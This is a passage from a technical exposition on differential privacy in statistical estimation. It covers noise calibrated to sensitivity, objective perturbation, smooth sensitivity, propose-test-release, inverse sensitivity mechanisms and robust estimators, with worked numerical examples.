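for some β above 1. (This β is unrelated to the tempering factor.) For yes-or-no data the integral is a sum over the two outcomes. The first term can't exceed zero, however badly the model fits the record. The second doesn't depend on the observed outcome, and it ensures that the method still finds the true parameter in large samples if the model is correct. As β approaches 1, the charge becomes the ordinary one, up to a constant.

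The table below compares the two charges for yes-or-no data with β = 4/3, each measured relative to a record that the model predicts with certainty.

| Probability the model gave the record | Ordinary charge | Charge with β = 4/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | 2.97 |
| Approaching 0 | No limit | Approaching 3 |

If f never exceeds M, a swap changes the charge by at most M^{β−1}/(β−1), and one draw is ε-differentially private with

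$$\varepsilon=\frac{2M^{\beta-1}}{\beta-1}.$$

Probabilities never exceed 1, so for yes-or-no data ε = 2/(β−1), which is 6 for β = 4/3 and 1 for β = 3. This holds for the beta-Bernoulli model over the full range of θ, logistic regression with inputs of any size, and neural network classifiers. For Gaussian data, M is finite as long as the model's standard deviation can't fall below some positive number s. With s = 1 and β = 2, ε is about 0.8, even if the records are unbounded.

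The units of measurement matter for Gaussian data because a density depends on them. If the bank measures balances in dollars and sets σ to 50,000, then M is about 0.000008. With β = 2, the privacy guarantee is extremely strong, but 100 accounts together change the log-posterior by less than 0.001, so the draw comes almost entirely from the prior. Measuring balances in units of 50,000 dollars gives ε = 0.8 and lets the data influence the draw much more. The bank must choose the units without looking at the private balances.

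Jewson and colleagues compared their method for logistic regression with two others, adding Laplace noise to the fitted parameters and sampling from the tempered posterior of Minami and colleagues. On simulated data, their method estimated the parameters most accurately as the number of records grew, and its advantage was larger at higher ε. It also generally predicted better on real datasets once they were large enough. In a simulated attack that tried to tell two neighbouring datasets apart, it generally had the lowest error for a given attacker success rate.

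They also trained small neural networks with ten hidden units to predict numerical outcomes. Differentially private gradient descent, which clips gradients and adds noise at every step, did better on small datasets, and the β-divergence posterior did better on larger ones. But the privacy guarantee for gradient descent covers every training step, while the one for the β-divergence posterior covers only a single exact draw.

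That requirement is the method's main weakness. The new loss generally isn't convex, so Lin and colleagues' sampler doesn't apply. Jewson and colleagues' experiments used a standard MCMC program, run until it gave no convergence warnings. They consider this reasonable evidence that the remaining δ is negligible, but it is not a proof. They also show that several private MCMC methods can sample from their posterior without clipping, but these methods only give a guarantee with δ above zero, and they use some of the privacy budget at every step.

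## Under what condition does adding noise to an estimate give a guarantee?

Finding the best-fitting parameters is usually much easier than drawing exactly from a posterior, and a curator can check an optimiser's result more easily than a sampler's. Adding noise to the estimate is therefore still attractive when its sensitivity is finite, and for many models the curator can make it finite.

### The exact condition

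Casacuberta and colleagues proved that Laplace noise of scale b gives ε-differential privacy exactly when the global sensitivity Δ is at most bε. For a list of parameters, Δ is an L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes.

Gaussian noise has a similar condition, with two differences. Its density depends only on the straight-line distance from the centre, so the relevant sensitivity is Δ₂, the largest straight-line (L2) distance that a swap can move the estimate. It also requires a δ above zero. If each coordinate gets independent noise with standard deviation σ, and a = Δ₂/σ, the mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when

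$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{a}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\right)-e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{a}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{a}\right)\le\delta,$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian falls below z. The first term is the probability, under one dataset, of the outputs whose privacy loss exceeds ε. The second is e^ε times the probability of the same outputs under the other dataset. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ must be at least 4.2Δ₂. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, use a simpler formula that is valid for every ε and asks for slightly more noise, 5.1Δ₂ in this case.

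When there are many parameters, the distance used to measure sensitivity affects how much noise is needed. If a swap can move each of 100 parameters by 0.01, the L1 sensitivity is 1 and the L2 sensitivity is 0.1. At ε = 1, Laplace noise has a standard deviation of 1.4 per parameter, while Gaussian noise with δ = 10⁻⁶ has a standard deviation of 0.42.

### Limiting how far training can move

Swapping one record moves the peak of a posterior by the change in slope divided by the curvature. This movement is bounded if no record can change the slope by more than a fixed amount and the curvature stays above a positive minimum. A Gaussian prior guarantees this minimum curvature.

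Write ℓᵢ(θ) for the loss of record i, meaning minus its log-likelihood. Suppose every possible record's loss is convex and *G-Lipschitz*, so that its slope never exceeds G in length. These are the assumptions that Minami and colleagues made for posterior sampling. With a Gaussian prior of variance τ² in each coordinate, the MAP estimate minimises

$$F(\theta)=\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)+\frac{\lVert\theta\rVert_2^2}{2\tau^2}.$$

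Let θ̂ be the minimum for the original dataset and θ̂′ the minimum after a swap.

1. The slope of F is zero at θ̂.
2. At θ̂′ the slope of the new objective is zero. The two objectives differ only in one record's loss, so the slope of F at θ̂′ has length at most 2G.
3. The prior's term has slope θ/τ², and convex losses can only add curvature. Between two points a distance D apart, the slope of F therefore changes by at least D/τ².

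Putting these together gives D/τ² ≤ 2G, or

$$\lVert\hat\theta-\hat\theta'\rVert_2\le 2G\tau^2.$$

Replacing a linear loss of slope G with one of slope −G moves the estimate by exactly this limit. Most real swaps move it far less. In the earlier logistic regression with 100 records, changing the last label moved the estimate from 4.6 to infinity. With a Gaussian prior of variance 1, the same change moves it from 3.14 to 3.36, a shift of 0.22, while the limit is 2. The noise must still be scaled to the limit, because other datasets may come closer to it.

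Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate (2011), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*, proved this result in the form that machine learning usually uses. They minimise the average loss plus a penalty (Λ/2)‖θ‖², for inputs of length at most 1 and losses with G = 1. Multiplying their objective by n turns it into F with τ² = 1/(nΛ), so the sensitivity is at most

$$\frac{2}{n\Lambda}.$$

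With 10,000 records and Λ = 0.01, the limit is 0.02. With Λ = 0.000001, it is 200, so a guarantee under a weak penalty requires enormous noise. The limit shrinks as n grows only because, with Λ fixed, the equivalent prior gets narrower. If the curator fixes τ instead, the limit does not depend on n, because in the worst case the data add no curvature.

Stopping the optimiser slightly early raises the limit only a little. The curator can choose g in advance and run the optimiser until the slope of F has length below g. The reported value then lies within gτ² of the true minimum, so the limit rises to 2(G + g)τ².

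### Why the earlier examples broke down

Each of the unstable estimates in the earlier sections violates at least one of the assumptions. The table covers the ones with convex losses.

| Example | Is the slope of each loss limited? | Is there guaranteed curvature? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of unlimited balances | No | Yes |
| Median of unlimited balances | Yes | No |
| Logistic regression, flat prior | Yes | No |
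| Linear regression, flat prior | No | No |

The average minimises squared error, whose slope grows with the size of the balance, which is why a Gaussian prior didn't help. The median minimises the sum of absolute errors. Each record contributes at most 1 to the slope of that sum, but the sum can be almost flat between zero and a billion, so one record can still move the median a long way. A Gaussian prior limits that movement, as it does for logistic regression. Linear regression needs more than a prior, because the slope of its squared error grows with θ as well as with the data.

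Convexity fails in the outbreak example because the parameter can only be one of two wells. It also fails for the mixture of two bell curves, because the mixture's negative logarithm bulges upwards between the two peaks.

The kind of penalty matters too. Penalising the sum of the parameters' absolute values, which corresponds to a Laplace prior, adds no curvature away from zero. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that one training record can then change the solution significantly.

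The assumptions are sufficient but not necessary. In the drug trial, the slope of the loss −ln θ is unbounded near zero, yet one patient can change the MAP estimate by at most 1/(n+2).

### What the noise costs

To get pure ε-differential privacy from an L2 limit, Chaudhuri and colleagues add a random vector v with density proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\Lambda\varepsilon}{2}\lVert v\rVert_2\right).$$

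With one parameter, this is Laplace noise. With d parameters, the noise has a uniformly random direction and an average length of 2d/(nΛε). Independent Laplace noise in each coordinate would also work, but the L1 sensitivity can be √d times the L2 sensitivity. Scaling the noise to that larger sensitivity would roughly double its expected squared length when d is large.

Chaudhuri and colleagues tested logistic regression on demographic records of 45,220 people, predicting from 105 features whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The table gives the error rates at ε = 0.1. Its last column is for a method that adds the noise to the training objective.

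| Penalty Λ | No privacy | Noise on the estimate | Noise in the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 17.6% | 43.1% | 23.7% |
| 0.003 | 19.0% | 31.6% | 21.6% |
| 0.01 | 23.2% | 24.0% | 23.1% |
| 0.03 | 24.8% | 24.6% | 24.8% |

Predicting a low income for everybody gives an error of about 25%, so adding noise to the estimate was barely useful at any penalty. At Λ = 0.001, the noise vector has an average length of about 50, which overwhelms the fit. At Λ = 0.01, its length is about 5, but the stronger penalty removes most of what the model could learn. Without privacy, a much weaker penalty brought the error down to 15.3%.

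The results were better on an easier task, detecting denial-of-service attacks in a sample of 70,000 network connections. Adding noise to the estimate gave an error of 3.0% at the best penalty, compared with 0.16% without privacy and about 20% for a constant prediction.

These figures don't account for the privacy lost in choosing Λ. Chaudhuri and colleagues picked the best Λ by comparing error rates, and a choice that depends on the private data can reveal something about them. They suggest choosing Λ on public data or splitting the private data into parts. In the second method, the curator trains a private model with a different Λ on each part but the last, counts each model's mistakes z on the last part, and selects a model with probability proportional to e^{−εz/2}. Each person's record is in only one part, so the whole procedure is ε-differentially private. The income dataset was too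 small to split this way.

### A proposal for shorter noise

*Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration Analysis of A Product Measure* (Liu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a different noise vector for models with many parameters. The researchers draw a uniformly random direction and multiply it by the absolute value of a single Gaussian number, suitably scaled. For δ = 10⁻⁵, they claim that this *product noise* has a smaller expected squared length than the classic Gaussian mechanism's noise with 14 or more parameters, and about 127 times smaller in very high dimensions. In their tests on a large text dataset at ε = 0.1, logistic regression with product noise added to the estimate was 95.6% accurate, higher than the 93.8% of their non-private baseline.

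However, their privacy proof has a gap. It compares the densities of the noise's length under two neighbouring datasets, but the privacy loss depends on the noise's density at a point. In M dimensions, the density at a point a distance r from the centre is the density of the length divided by the area of a sphere of radius r, which is proportional to r^{M−1}. The proof leaves out this factor, and including it shows that the density of product noise spikes sharply around the true estimate.

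For example, with 100 parameters, ε = 0.1 and a δ of about 10⁻⁶, Liu and colleagues' formula sets the noise scale to about 59 times the sensitivity Δ₂. The published value then lies within Δ₂/2 of the true estimate about 0.7% of the time. If a neighbouring dataset's estimate is Δ₂ away, its output has practically no chance of landing in the same region, because the noise would have to point in almost exactly the right direction. The true δ is therefore at least 0.007, thousands of times the intended value. The accuracy results may be correct, but they were obtained without the stated privacy.

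Chaudhuri and colleagues' noise has no such spike. The density of its length contains the factor r^{d−1}, which cancels the area of the sphere.

### Where noisy estimates and posterior draws meet

If the loss is convex and G-Lipschitz and the prior is Gaussian, a curator can publish either a noisy MAP estimate or a draw from the posterior. The two methods give the same privacy guarantee if the noise is as wide as the prior.

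For two Gaussians with standard deviation σ and centres a distance s apart, the Rényi divergence of order α is αs²/(2σ²). A swap moves the MAP estimate by at most s = 2Gτ². With noise of standard deviation σ = τ, the divergence is therefore at most

$$\frac{\alpha\,(2G\tau^2)^2}{2\tau^2}=2\alpha G^2\tau^2.$$

This is exactly the limit that Zhou and Liu proved for one posterior draw.

In the example with 10,000 records and Λ = 0.01, the equivalent prior has a standard deviation of 0.1. A swap moves the estimate by at most 0.02, or 0.2 standard deviations of the noise, which gives ε ≈ 0.83 at δ = 10⁻⁶. With Λ = 0.000001, the prior's standard deviation is 10 and a swap can move the estimate by 20 standard deviations. The guaranteed ε is then nearly 300 for both the noisy estimate and the posterior draw.

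The match occurs because the two methods are the same operation when every record's log-likelihood is linear in θ over the relevant range. The posterior is then a Gaussian with standard deviation τ centred on the MAP estimate, so drawing from it is the same as adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation τ to that estimate. This is also the worst case for both methods, since linear log-likelihoods add no curvature.

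When the data add curvature, the posterior is narrower than the prior. For example, if the prior has a curvature of 100 and the records add 900, the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.03, compared with 0.1 for the noise on the MAP estimate. A draw from the posterior is therefore more accurate for the same guarantee. But a noisy estimate doesn't require an exact draw from the posterior, and the curator can strengthen its privacy just by adding more noise.

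### Limiting the range of the parameters

A cruder way to make the sensitivity finite is to fix a range for θ before looking at the data, say from −R to R, and report the best fit inside it. Swapping one record then moves the estimate by at most 2R, so Laplace noise of scale 2R/ε gives ε-differential privacy. This requires no convexity, no prior and no limit on the records. But at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 2.8R, which is larger than the range's full width of 2R, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

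The curator must clip the estimate to a fixed range before adding the noise. Suppose two neighbouring datasets give estimates of 10,000 and −10,000, and the curator adds Laplace noise of scale 10, then clips the result to the range from −1 to 1. The published value will almost certainly be 1 for the first dataset and −1 for the second, so it reveals which dataset was used.

Restricting the parameter θ to a range gives a tighter limit on how far the estimate can move when combined with a prior. In linear regression with one parameter and with inputs and outcomes between −1 and 1, the slope of a record's squared-error loss is x(xθ − y). This slope is unbounded if θ is unbounded, but its absolute value is at most R + 1 if θ stays between −R and R. The proof for the MAP estimate still holds when θ is restricted to this range. With R = 1, error variance 1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.1,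 replacing one record moves the estimate by at most 2 × 2 × 0.01 = 0.04, while the range alone would give a limit of 2.

Lowy and Razaviyayn similarly assume that the minimum lies in a known ball and that the slope is limited inside it. For losses with sharp corners, they also move the noisy estimate back into the ball, which improves accuracy without weakening the privacy guarantee. Their results cover objectives that aren't averages, such as the largest loss of any record. A single record can determine that whole objective, so the limit on its influence doesn't necessarily shrink as the dataset grows.

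### Putting the noise into the objective

*Objective perturbation*, the method in the last column of the table of error rates, adds the noise before training finishes. The curator draws a random vector v, adds the term v·θ to F, and publishes the θ that exactly minimizes the sum.

The privacy proof starts from the published θ. The slope of the tilted objective is zero there, so v must equal minus the slope of F at θ. Each dataset therefore has exactly one v that leads to a given θ. When G = 1, swapping a record changes that v by at most 2, however flat F is. If v has density proportional to e^{−ε′‖v‖/2}, the swap changes its density by a factor of at most e^{ε′}.

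A swap also changes the curvature of F, and with it how densely the possible outputs crowd together around θ. To limit this effect, Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that the loss, as a function of the model's prediction, has a curvature of at most c. The additional factor is then at most (1 + cτ²)², so the curator sets

$$\varepsilon'=\varepsilon-2\ln(1+c\tau^2).$$

For logistic regression, c = 1/4. With τ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, ε′ is 0.095, so this correction uses little of the privacy budget. If ε′ is zero or negative, the method strengthens the penalty.

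Tilting the objective can disturb the estimate less than adding noise after training, because curvature from the data reduces how far the tilt moves the minimum. A tilt moves the minimum by roughly the length of v divided by the curvature of F. In a direction where the prior supplies a curvature of 100 and the data another 900, the minimum moves only about a tenth as far as it would with the prior alone. Noise added after training has to be scaled as if the data supplied no curvature.

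In experiments by Chaudhuri and colleagues, objective perturbation had a lower error than adding noise to the estimate when each method used its best penalty. The errors were 21.6% and 24.0% on the income data, and 1.1% and 3.0% on the network data. But in *Differentially Private Learning Beyond the Classical Dimensionality Regime*, Dwork, Tankala and Zhang (2025) calculate the errors of both methods when the number of parameters is comparable to the number of records, and find settings in which adding noise to the estimate does better on average.

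They also show how objective perturbation can fail. In linear regression with almost no penalty and twice as many records as parameters, a tilt of strength ν adds about 2ν² to the average squared error per parameter. With fewer records than parameters, some directions have almost no curvature, so the error grows without limit as the penalty shrinks, however weak the tilt is.

The guarantee from objective perturbation also depends on reaching the exact minimum. Liu and colleagues describe an existing variant that accepts an approximate minimum and adds noise a second time to mask the remaining error.

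### Adding noise before the fit

For some models, the curator can add noise even earlier. In an *exponential family*, such as the beta-Bernoulli model or the Gaussian with known variance, the posterior depends on the data only through a few totals, called *sufficient statistics*. Foulds and colleagues add Laplace noise to these totals and then compute the posterior as usual. Everything computed from the noisy totals is private, including the MAP estimate.

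Adding noise to the totals used to compute an estimate can give a guarantee even if the estimate has unbounded sensitivity. In the linear regression through the origin, the estimate is Σxy/Σx², which can jump between 10,000 and −10,000 because the denominator can be close to zero. But if all inputs and outcomes lie between −1 and 1, swapping one record changes the two totals, Σxy and Σx², by at most 2.25 in L1 distance. Adding Laplace noise of scale 2.25/ε to each total is therefore enough for ε-differential privacy.

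With 10,000 records spread evenly over the range of x, Σx² is about 3,300. At ε = 1, the noise on each total has a standard deviation of about 3.2, which changes a slope of 0.5 by only about 0.001. If nearly all the inputs are zero, the noise is much larger than both totals. The result is still private but gives almost no information about the slope.

The totals must also have finite sensitivity, so to estimate the mean of a Gaussian, the curator still has to clip the records first. Yes-or-no data needs no clipping, and θ can range from 0 to 1. Posterior sampling required a narrower range of θ for a pure guarantee.

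Noise on the totals also becomes negligible as the dataset grows. Foulds and colleagues compare methods by the ratio of their variance to the lowest possible variance without privacy, in the limit of many records.

| What the curator publishes | Variance relative to the best possible |
|---|---|
| Posterior mean computed from noisy totals | 1 |
| One draw from the posterior given noisy totals | 2 |
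| One draw at temperature T | 1 + T |

Sampling at temperature T is the same as tempering with β = 1/T, and the last row matches the variance that Wang and colleagues found. For a given ε, T is 2C/ε, where C is the most a swap can change the log-likelihood. The draw therefore stays noisier by the same factor however large the dataset gets.

In the drug trial, with recovery probabilities restricted to between 0.1 and 0.9 and ε = 1, T is 4.4, so a draw has about 5.4 times the best possible variance when the trial is large. Adding Laplace noise of scale 1 to the number of recoveries instead adds a variance of 2. If 70% of patients recover on average, the number of recoveries among 1,000 patients already has a variance of 210, so the noise increases the total by about 1%. Among ten patients, the variance is only 2.1, so the noise nearly doubles it.

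Posterior sampling can still be more accurate for very small datasets, but in a simulation by Foulds and colleagues at ε = 0.1, this held only up to about ten observations. On the military logs, adding noise to the totals predicted held-out records better than posterior sampling did for Iraq, where each month and region had many entries. The two methods were closer for Afghanistan, where most had far fewer entries.

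The efficiency result assumes that the records really come from the model and that the true parameter is not at the edge of its range, as a recovery probability of exactly 1 would be. It also requires a short list of totals. Logistic regression has no such list, because its likelihood depends on every input separately. Neural networks also lack one, and their losses aren't convex.

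## Can noise fitted to the actual dataset replace a worst-case bound?

The methods so far scale their noise to the least stable possible dataset, even if the actual dataset is far more stable. The proof that fixed-size noise fails does not cover noise that depends on the data, so a curator could try to measure how far one swap can move the estimate on the actual dataset x, and add only enough noise to hide a change of that size. This distance is the *local sensitivity*, written LS(x). The global sensitivity is its largest value over all datasets.

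For the median of an odd number of balances, the local sensitivity is the larger of the two gaps between the middle balance and the balances ranked just below and above it. Even if balances have no upper limit, this is finite on every dataset of three or more balances. The average of such balances has infinite local sensitivity on every dataset, because replacing one balance with a large enough one can move the average by any amount. Fitting the noise to the data can therefore help only with estimates whose local sensitivity is finite on at least some datasets.

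### How the amount of noise reveals a record

*Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis* (Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, 2007) uses the median to show that noise scaled to the local sensitivity isn't private. Suppose a bank's balances can range from zero to a billion, and of its 101 balances, 52 are zero and 49 are a billion. The median is zero, and changing any one balance leaves it at zero, so the local sensitivity is zero.

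Changing one of the zeros to a billion gives the unstable dataset from the earlier median example, with 51 zeros and 50 values of a billion. Its median is still zero, but its local sensitivity is a billion.

If a bank scales Laplace noise to the local sensitivity, it publishes exactly zero for the first dataset and, with probability 1, a nonzero value for its neighbour. No finite ε with δ below 1 satisfies the privacy inequality for this pair. The two medians are equal, so the leak comes entirely from the amount of noise.

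### Smooth sensitivity

The remedy of Nissim and colleagues is a noise scale that changes only slightly from one dataset to its neighbours. For a chosen β above zero, they define the *smooth sensitivity* as

$$S_\beta(x)=\max_{y}\;\mathrm{LS}(y)\,e^{-\beta\,d(x,y)},$$

where d(x, y) is the number of records in which the datasets x and y differ. An unstable dataset k swaps away still counts, but at a discount of e^{−βk}. Since one swap changes every distance d by at most 1, it changes S by a factor of at most e^β. S is also never below the local sensitivity, because y can be x itself. Nissim and colleagues prove that no smaller quantity has both properties.

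Swapping one record now both shifts and rescales the output distribution, and the privacy proof allows ε/2 for each effect. The ratio between two Laplace densities with different scales grows without limit in the tails, so Laplace noise of scale 2S/ε gives only (ε, δ)-differential privacy, with β at most ε/(2 ln(2/δ)). Cauchy noise of scale 6S/ε gives pure ε-differential privacy with β = ε/6, because rescaling a Cauchy distribution changes its density by a bounded factor everywhere.

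Suppose a bank has 10,001 balances spaced 10 dollars apart from 0 to 100,000 dollars, and caps each balance at a billion dollars. The local sensitivity of the median is 10. Moving k balances from near the middle to the ends of the range could open a gap of 10(k+1) dollars beside the median. At ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the discounted gap is largest at k = 57, which gives S = 217. The Laplace noise then has a scale of about 870 dollars, compared with two billion if the bank used the global sensitivity.

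The billion-dollar limit still matters in smaller datasets. With 1,001 balances spaced 100 dollars apart, 500 swaps can open a gap of nearly a billion dollars beside the median. The discount for 500 swaps is 0.00018, so S is at least 181,000 and the noise overwhelms the median. In *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics*, Dwork and Lei (2009) object that a single extremely distant outlier can have the same effect, even when the local sensitivity is zero.

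If balances have no limit, smooth sensitivity fails. Any dataset can be changed into any other in at most n swaps, so S is at least e^{−βn} times the global sensitivity. If the global sensitivity is infinite, S is infinite on every dataset, so the curator must still assume or enforce a range. *Differential Privacy for Generalized Entropy Indices of Income Inequality* (2026), which applies smooth sensitivity to measures of inequality, restricts all incomes to a known interval.

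### Propose-test-release

Dwork and Lei's method, *propose-test-release*, doesn't need a range because it lets the curator withhold an answer. For the median, it works as follows.

1. **Propose.** The curator divides the number line into bins of width h, which is the proposed limit on how far one swap can move the median.
2. **Test.** The curator counts how many records would have to change to move the median out of its current bin, then adds Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the count. One swap changes the count by at most 1, so the noisy count is ε-differentially private.
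3. **Release.** If the noisy count is at or below a threshold T, the curator announces only that the test failed. Otherwise the curator publishes the median plus Laplace noise of scale h/ε.

When the true count is 2 or more, every neighbouring dataset has its median in the same bin, so noise scaled to h hides the difference. When the true count is 1, some swap moves the median out of the bin, perhaps by a billion, and publishing it would be unsafe. The noise can still lift that count above the threshold, with probability

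$$\tfrac12 e^{-\varepsilon(T-1)}.$$

The parameter δ accounts for this chance of wrongly passing the test. At ε = 0.5, a threshold of 27.2 makes that chance one in a million. The test and the release each contribute ε to the privacy loss, so the whole procedure is (2ε, δ)-differentially private.

Dwork and Lei use thresholds that grow with the square of ln n, so δ shrinks faster than any power of 1/n. But δ can still be too large for datasets of practical size. With 1,000 records, ε = 0.1 and T = 1 + (ln n)², δ is about 0.004.

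A stable median can fail the test because it lies near the edge of a bin, so Dwork and Lei try a second set of bins, shifted by half a bin width. They also need to choose a sensible h without knowing the scale of the data, so they use a private estimate of the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. That estimate also uses propose-test-release, with bins for the logarithm of the range.

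No record needs an upper limit, because the test counts records regardless of their size. Raising the highest balance from $100,000 to $1 trillion doesn't change the count for the median. The curator does have to accept that there may be no answer. Dwork and Lei prove that the probability of no answer approaches zero as the dataset grows, if the records are independent draws from a distribution with positive density at the median and the quartiles. Privacy doesn't depend on that assumption. For the average of balances with no upper limit, though, the count is always 1, so the test nearly always fails.

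*One-Shot Private Confidence Regions via Resampling* (2026) combines this approach with smooth sensitivity. Swapping one record changes the logarithm of S by at most β, so a curator can add noise to that logarithm to get a private upper bound on the local sensitivity. The curator then protects the estimate with Gaussian noise scaled to this bound, and δ covers the small probability that the bound is too low. This version needs a finite S, and therefore a bounded range for the data.

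### Counting the swaps behind each answer

Asi and Duchi (2020), in *Near Instance-Optimality in Differential Privacy*, study a method that reverses the question. Local sensitivity measures how far one swap can move the estimate. The *inverse sensitivity mechanism* counts how many swaps it would take to move the estimate to a given value t:

$$\mathrm{len}(x;t)=\min\{\,d(x,x')\,:\,f(x')=t\,\}.$$

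The mechanism draws t with probability proportional to e^{−ε·len(x;t)/2}. If t is k swaps away from x, it is at most k + 1 swaps away from any neighbour of x. Therefore len(x;t) has sensitivity 1 whatever f is, and the exponential mechanism gives pure ε-differential privacy.

In the outbreak example, with 51 patients near one well and 50 near the other, one swap changes which well has more patients. At ε = 2, the mechanism selects the first well with probability 0.731, the same as the posterior draw. This probability again does not depend on the distance between the wells.

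For the median, len is the number of balances between the dataset's median and a value t. Each of these balances multiplies the density at t by e^{−ε/2}. The next table compares the methods on the 10,001 evenly spaced balances at a total ε of 0.5, with a δ of 10⁻⁶ for the methods that need one.

| Method | Guarantee | Half the published values fall within |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise, global sensitivity | Pure | 1.4 billion dollars |
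| Propose-test-release, bins of 2,000 dollars | With δ | 5,500 dollars |
| Smooth sensitivity, Laplace noise | With δ | 600 dollars |
| Smooth sensitivity, Cauchy noise | Pure | 580 dollars |
| Inverse sensitivity | Pure | 28 dollars |

Asi and Duchi prove that, for a broad class of functions, the inverse sensitivity mechanism outperforms the Laplace and smooth Laplace mechanisms on every dataset. This class includes all continuous real-valued functions on convex domains.

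It also removes the leak from the bank's 101 balances. Every positive value up to a billion is two swaps away from the dataset with 52 zeros and one swap away from its neighbour. For each dataset, all these values are equally likely, so the output can't be used to tell which dataset the bank holds or to learn anything about the median.

The density is flat between one balance and the next. Durfee (2025), in *Unifying Laplace Mechanism with Instance Optimality in Differential Privacy*, makes it fall steadily instead. For each number of swaps k, let the k-th interval on either side of the estimate hold the values that k swaps can reach but k − 1 cannot. Durfee's *piecewise Laplace mechanism* works in two steps:

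- It picks an interval with probability proportional to its length times e^{−εk/2}.
- Within that interval it draws a value from an exponential distribution, cut off at the interval's end, whose scale is proportional to the interval's length.

The resulting mechanism adds Laplace noise whose scale changes with distance from the estimate. Near the estimate, the scale reflects how far one swap can move the estimate, and further out it reflects how much further each additional swap can move it. If every interval has length Δ, the global sensitivity, the mechanism becomes ordinary Laplace noise of scale 2Δ/ε. Durfee proves that the new mechanism has the same privacy guarantee as inverse sensitivity and, for the same class of functions, is at least as likely as inverse sensitivity to land within any given distance of the estimate. In the bank's example, the gain is negligible at ε = 0.5, but at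 ε = 5 the typical error falls from 5.4 dollars to 2.8.

Both mechanisms generally need a limit on the range of outputs. Moving the median to any value beyond the largest balance takes the same number of swaps, so on an infinite line the probabilities could not add up to 1. In a large dataset the limit can be very high. With 10,001 balances, a limit of 10⁵⁰⁰ dollars would make no noticeable difference, because moving the median beyond the largest balance takes 5,001 swaps. With 101 balances spaced 1,000 dollars apart, a limit of a billion dollars already puts 29% of draws beyond the largest balance. For an average without limits, one swap can reach any value above the current average, so the mechanism's output depends very little on the data.

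The other obstacle is computation. Counting the swaps is easy for a median, but for a trained model it may require searching an enormous number of possible datasets.

### Estimates that nobody can analyse

Rubinstein and Aldà offer a way to choose the noise when f is a computer program too complicated for a proof. The bank's default times had a simple formula for the chance of a large change. Their *sensitivity sampler* replaces the formula with simulation:

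1. Choose a distribution P for the records, without using the private data.
2. Draw n + 1 records from P and run f on the first n. Then swap the last of these for the spare record, run f again, and note how far the result moved.
3. Repeat m times, sort the distances, and use one near the top of the list as the sensitivity.

If the curator takes the largest distance, about 1,440 repetitions are enough for a failure share γ of 5%. In an experiment with support vector machines, a type of classifier, Rubinstein and Aldà found sampled sensitivities of about 0.01, while the proved bounds were around 20 or more.

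As with the default times, the result is *random differential privacy*, which exempts a share γ of the neighbouring pairs drawn from P. This guarantee is weaker than one that allows a δ, which limits the total slack on every dataset. On the exempted pairs, the privacy loss has no limit, and every output may reveal which dataset is the true one. The guarantee also doesn't cover a dataset that someone has tampered with.

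The records need no upper limit, but P must match their true distribution. If the true distribution differs from P by a Kullback–Leibler divergence of τ per record, Rubinstein and Aldà can guarantee only that the failure share is at most γ + √((n+1)τ/2). With 1,000 records and a τ of only 0.0001, the square-root term adds 22 percentage points to the bound. With 20,000 records and the same τ, it adds 100, so the bound no longer guarantees anything.

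A curator can keep full differential privacy for an arbitrary program f by splitting the data. In the *sample-and-aggregate* method of Nissim and colleagues, the curator runs f separately on disjoint parts of the dataset and combines the results privately. One record can affect only one run, however sensitive f is, but each run uses only a fraction of the data.

Steinke and Steinke (2025), in *Privately Estimating Black-Box Statistics*, give each run more data than sample-and-aggregate does by using overlapping parts. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, leaving out a slowly growing factor, sample-and-aggregate needs 15 runs on a fifteenth of the data each. Cutting the data into 16 parts and running f on every pair of parts doubles the data per run to about an eighth, but takes 120 runs. Steinke and Steinke also prove that no private method for arbitrary functions can work with far fewer runs. For unbounded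 data, their method requires outputs to come from a finite list fixed in advance, although the list can be extremely long with little drawback. The method is accurate only if f works well on the smaller datasets.

### Why robust estimators suit privacy

Robust estimators still work when some of the records are wrong. *Privately Estimating Monotone Statistics in Polynomial Time* (2026) describes starting from a robust estimator as a recurring theme in the design of private algorithms. Robustness and privacy are closely related because both limit how much a few changed records can affect the output.

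Every accurate private procedure is also robust. Suppose a procedure with ε = 0.1 gives a bad answer with probability at most one in a million. Changing k records multiplies that probability by at most e^{kε}, so after 69 changes it is still at most about 0.1%.

Converting a robust estimator into a private one is harder, because a robust estimator may be deterministic. One approach resembles inverse sensitivity. The curator scores each candidate value by how many records would have to change before the robust estimator returned something close to it, then draws a value using the exponential mechanism. If the estimator is robust, distant values require many changes and are very unlikely to be drawn. Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2023) and Northeastern University's *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* both present black-box conversions of this general kind.

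With many parameters, distant values are also far more numerous. A ball of radius R in d dimensions has (R/α)^d times the volume of a ball of radius α. If the estimator stays within α of the truth until a share η of the records has changed, the score has to outweigh this ratio, which requires roughly

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{2d\,\ln(R/\alpha)}{\varepsilon\,\eta}$$

records. With ten parameters, ε = 1, η = 0.1 and an R a million times α, that is about 2,800 records. Doubling R adds only 139 more, whereas Laplace noise scaled to R would double in size.

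### Gaussian means and linear regression

In *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation*, Chen, Ding, Majid and McKelvie use this connection to estimate the posterior mean privately. In their first problem, each record is a list of d numbers drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate and an unknown mean, which has a known Gaussian prior.

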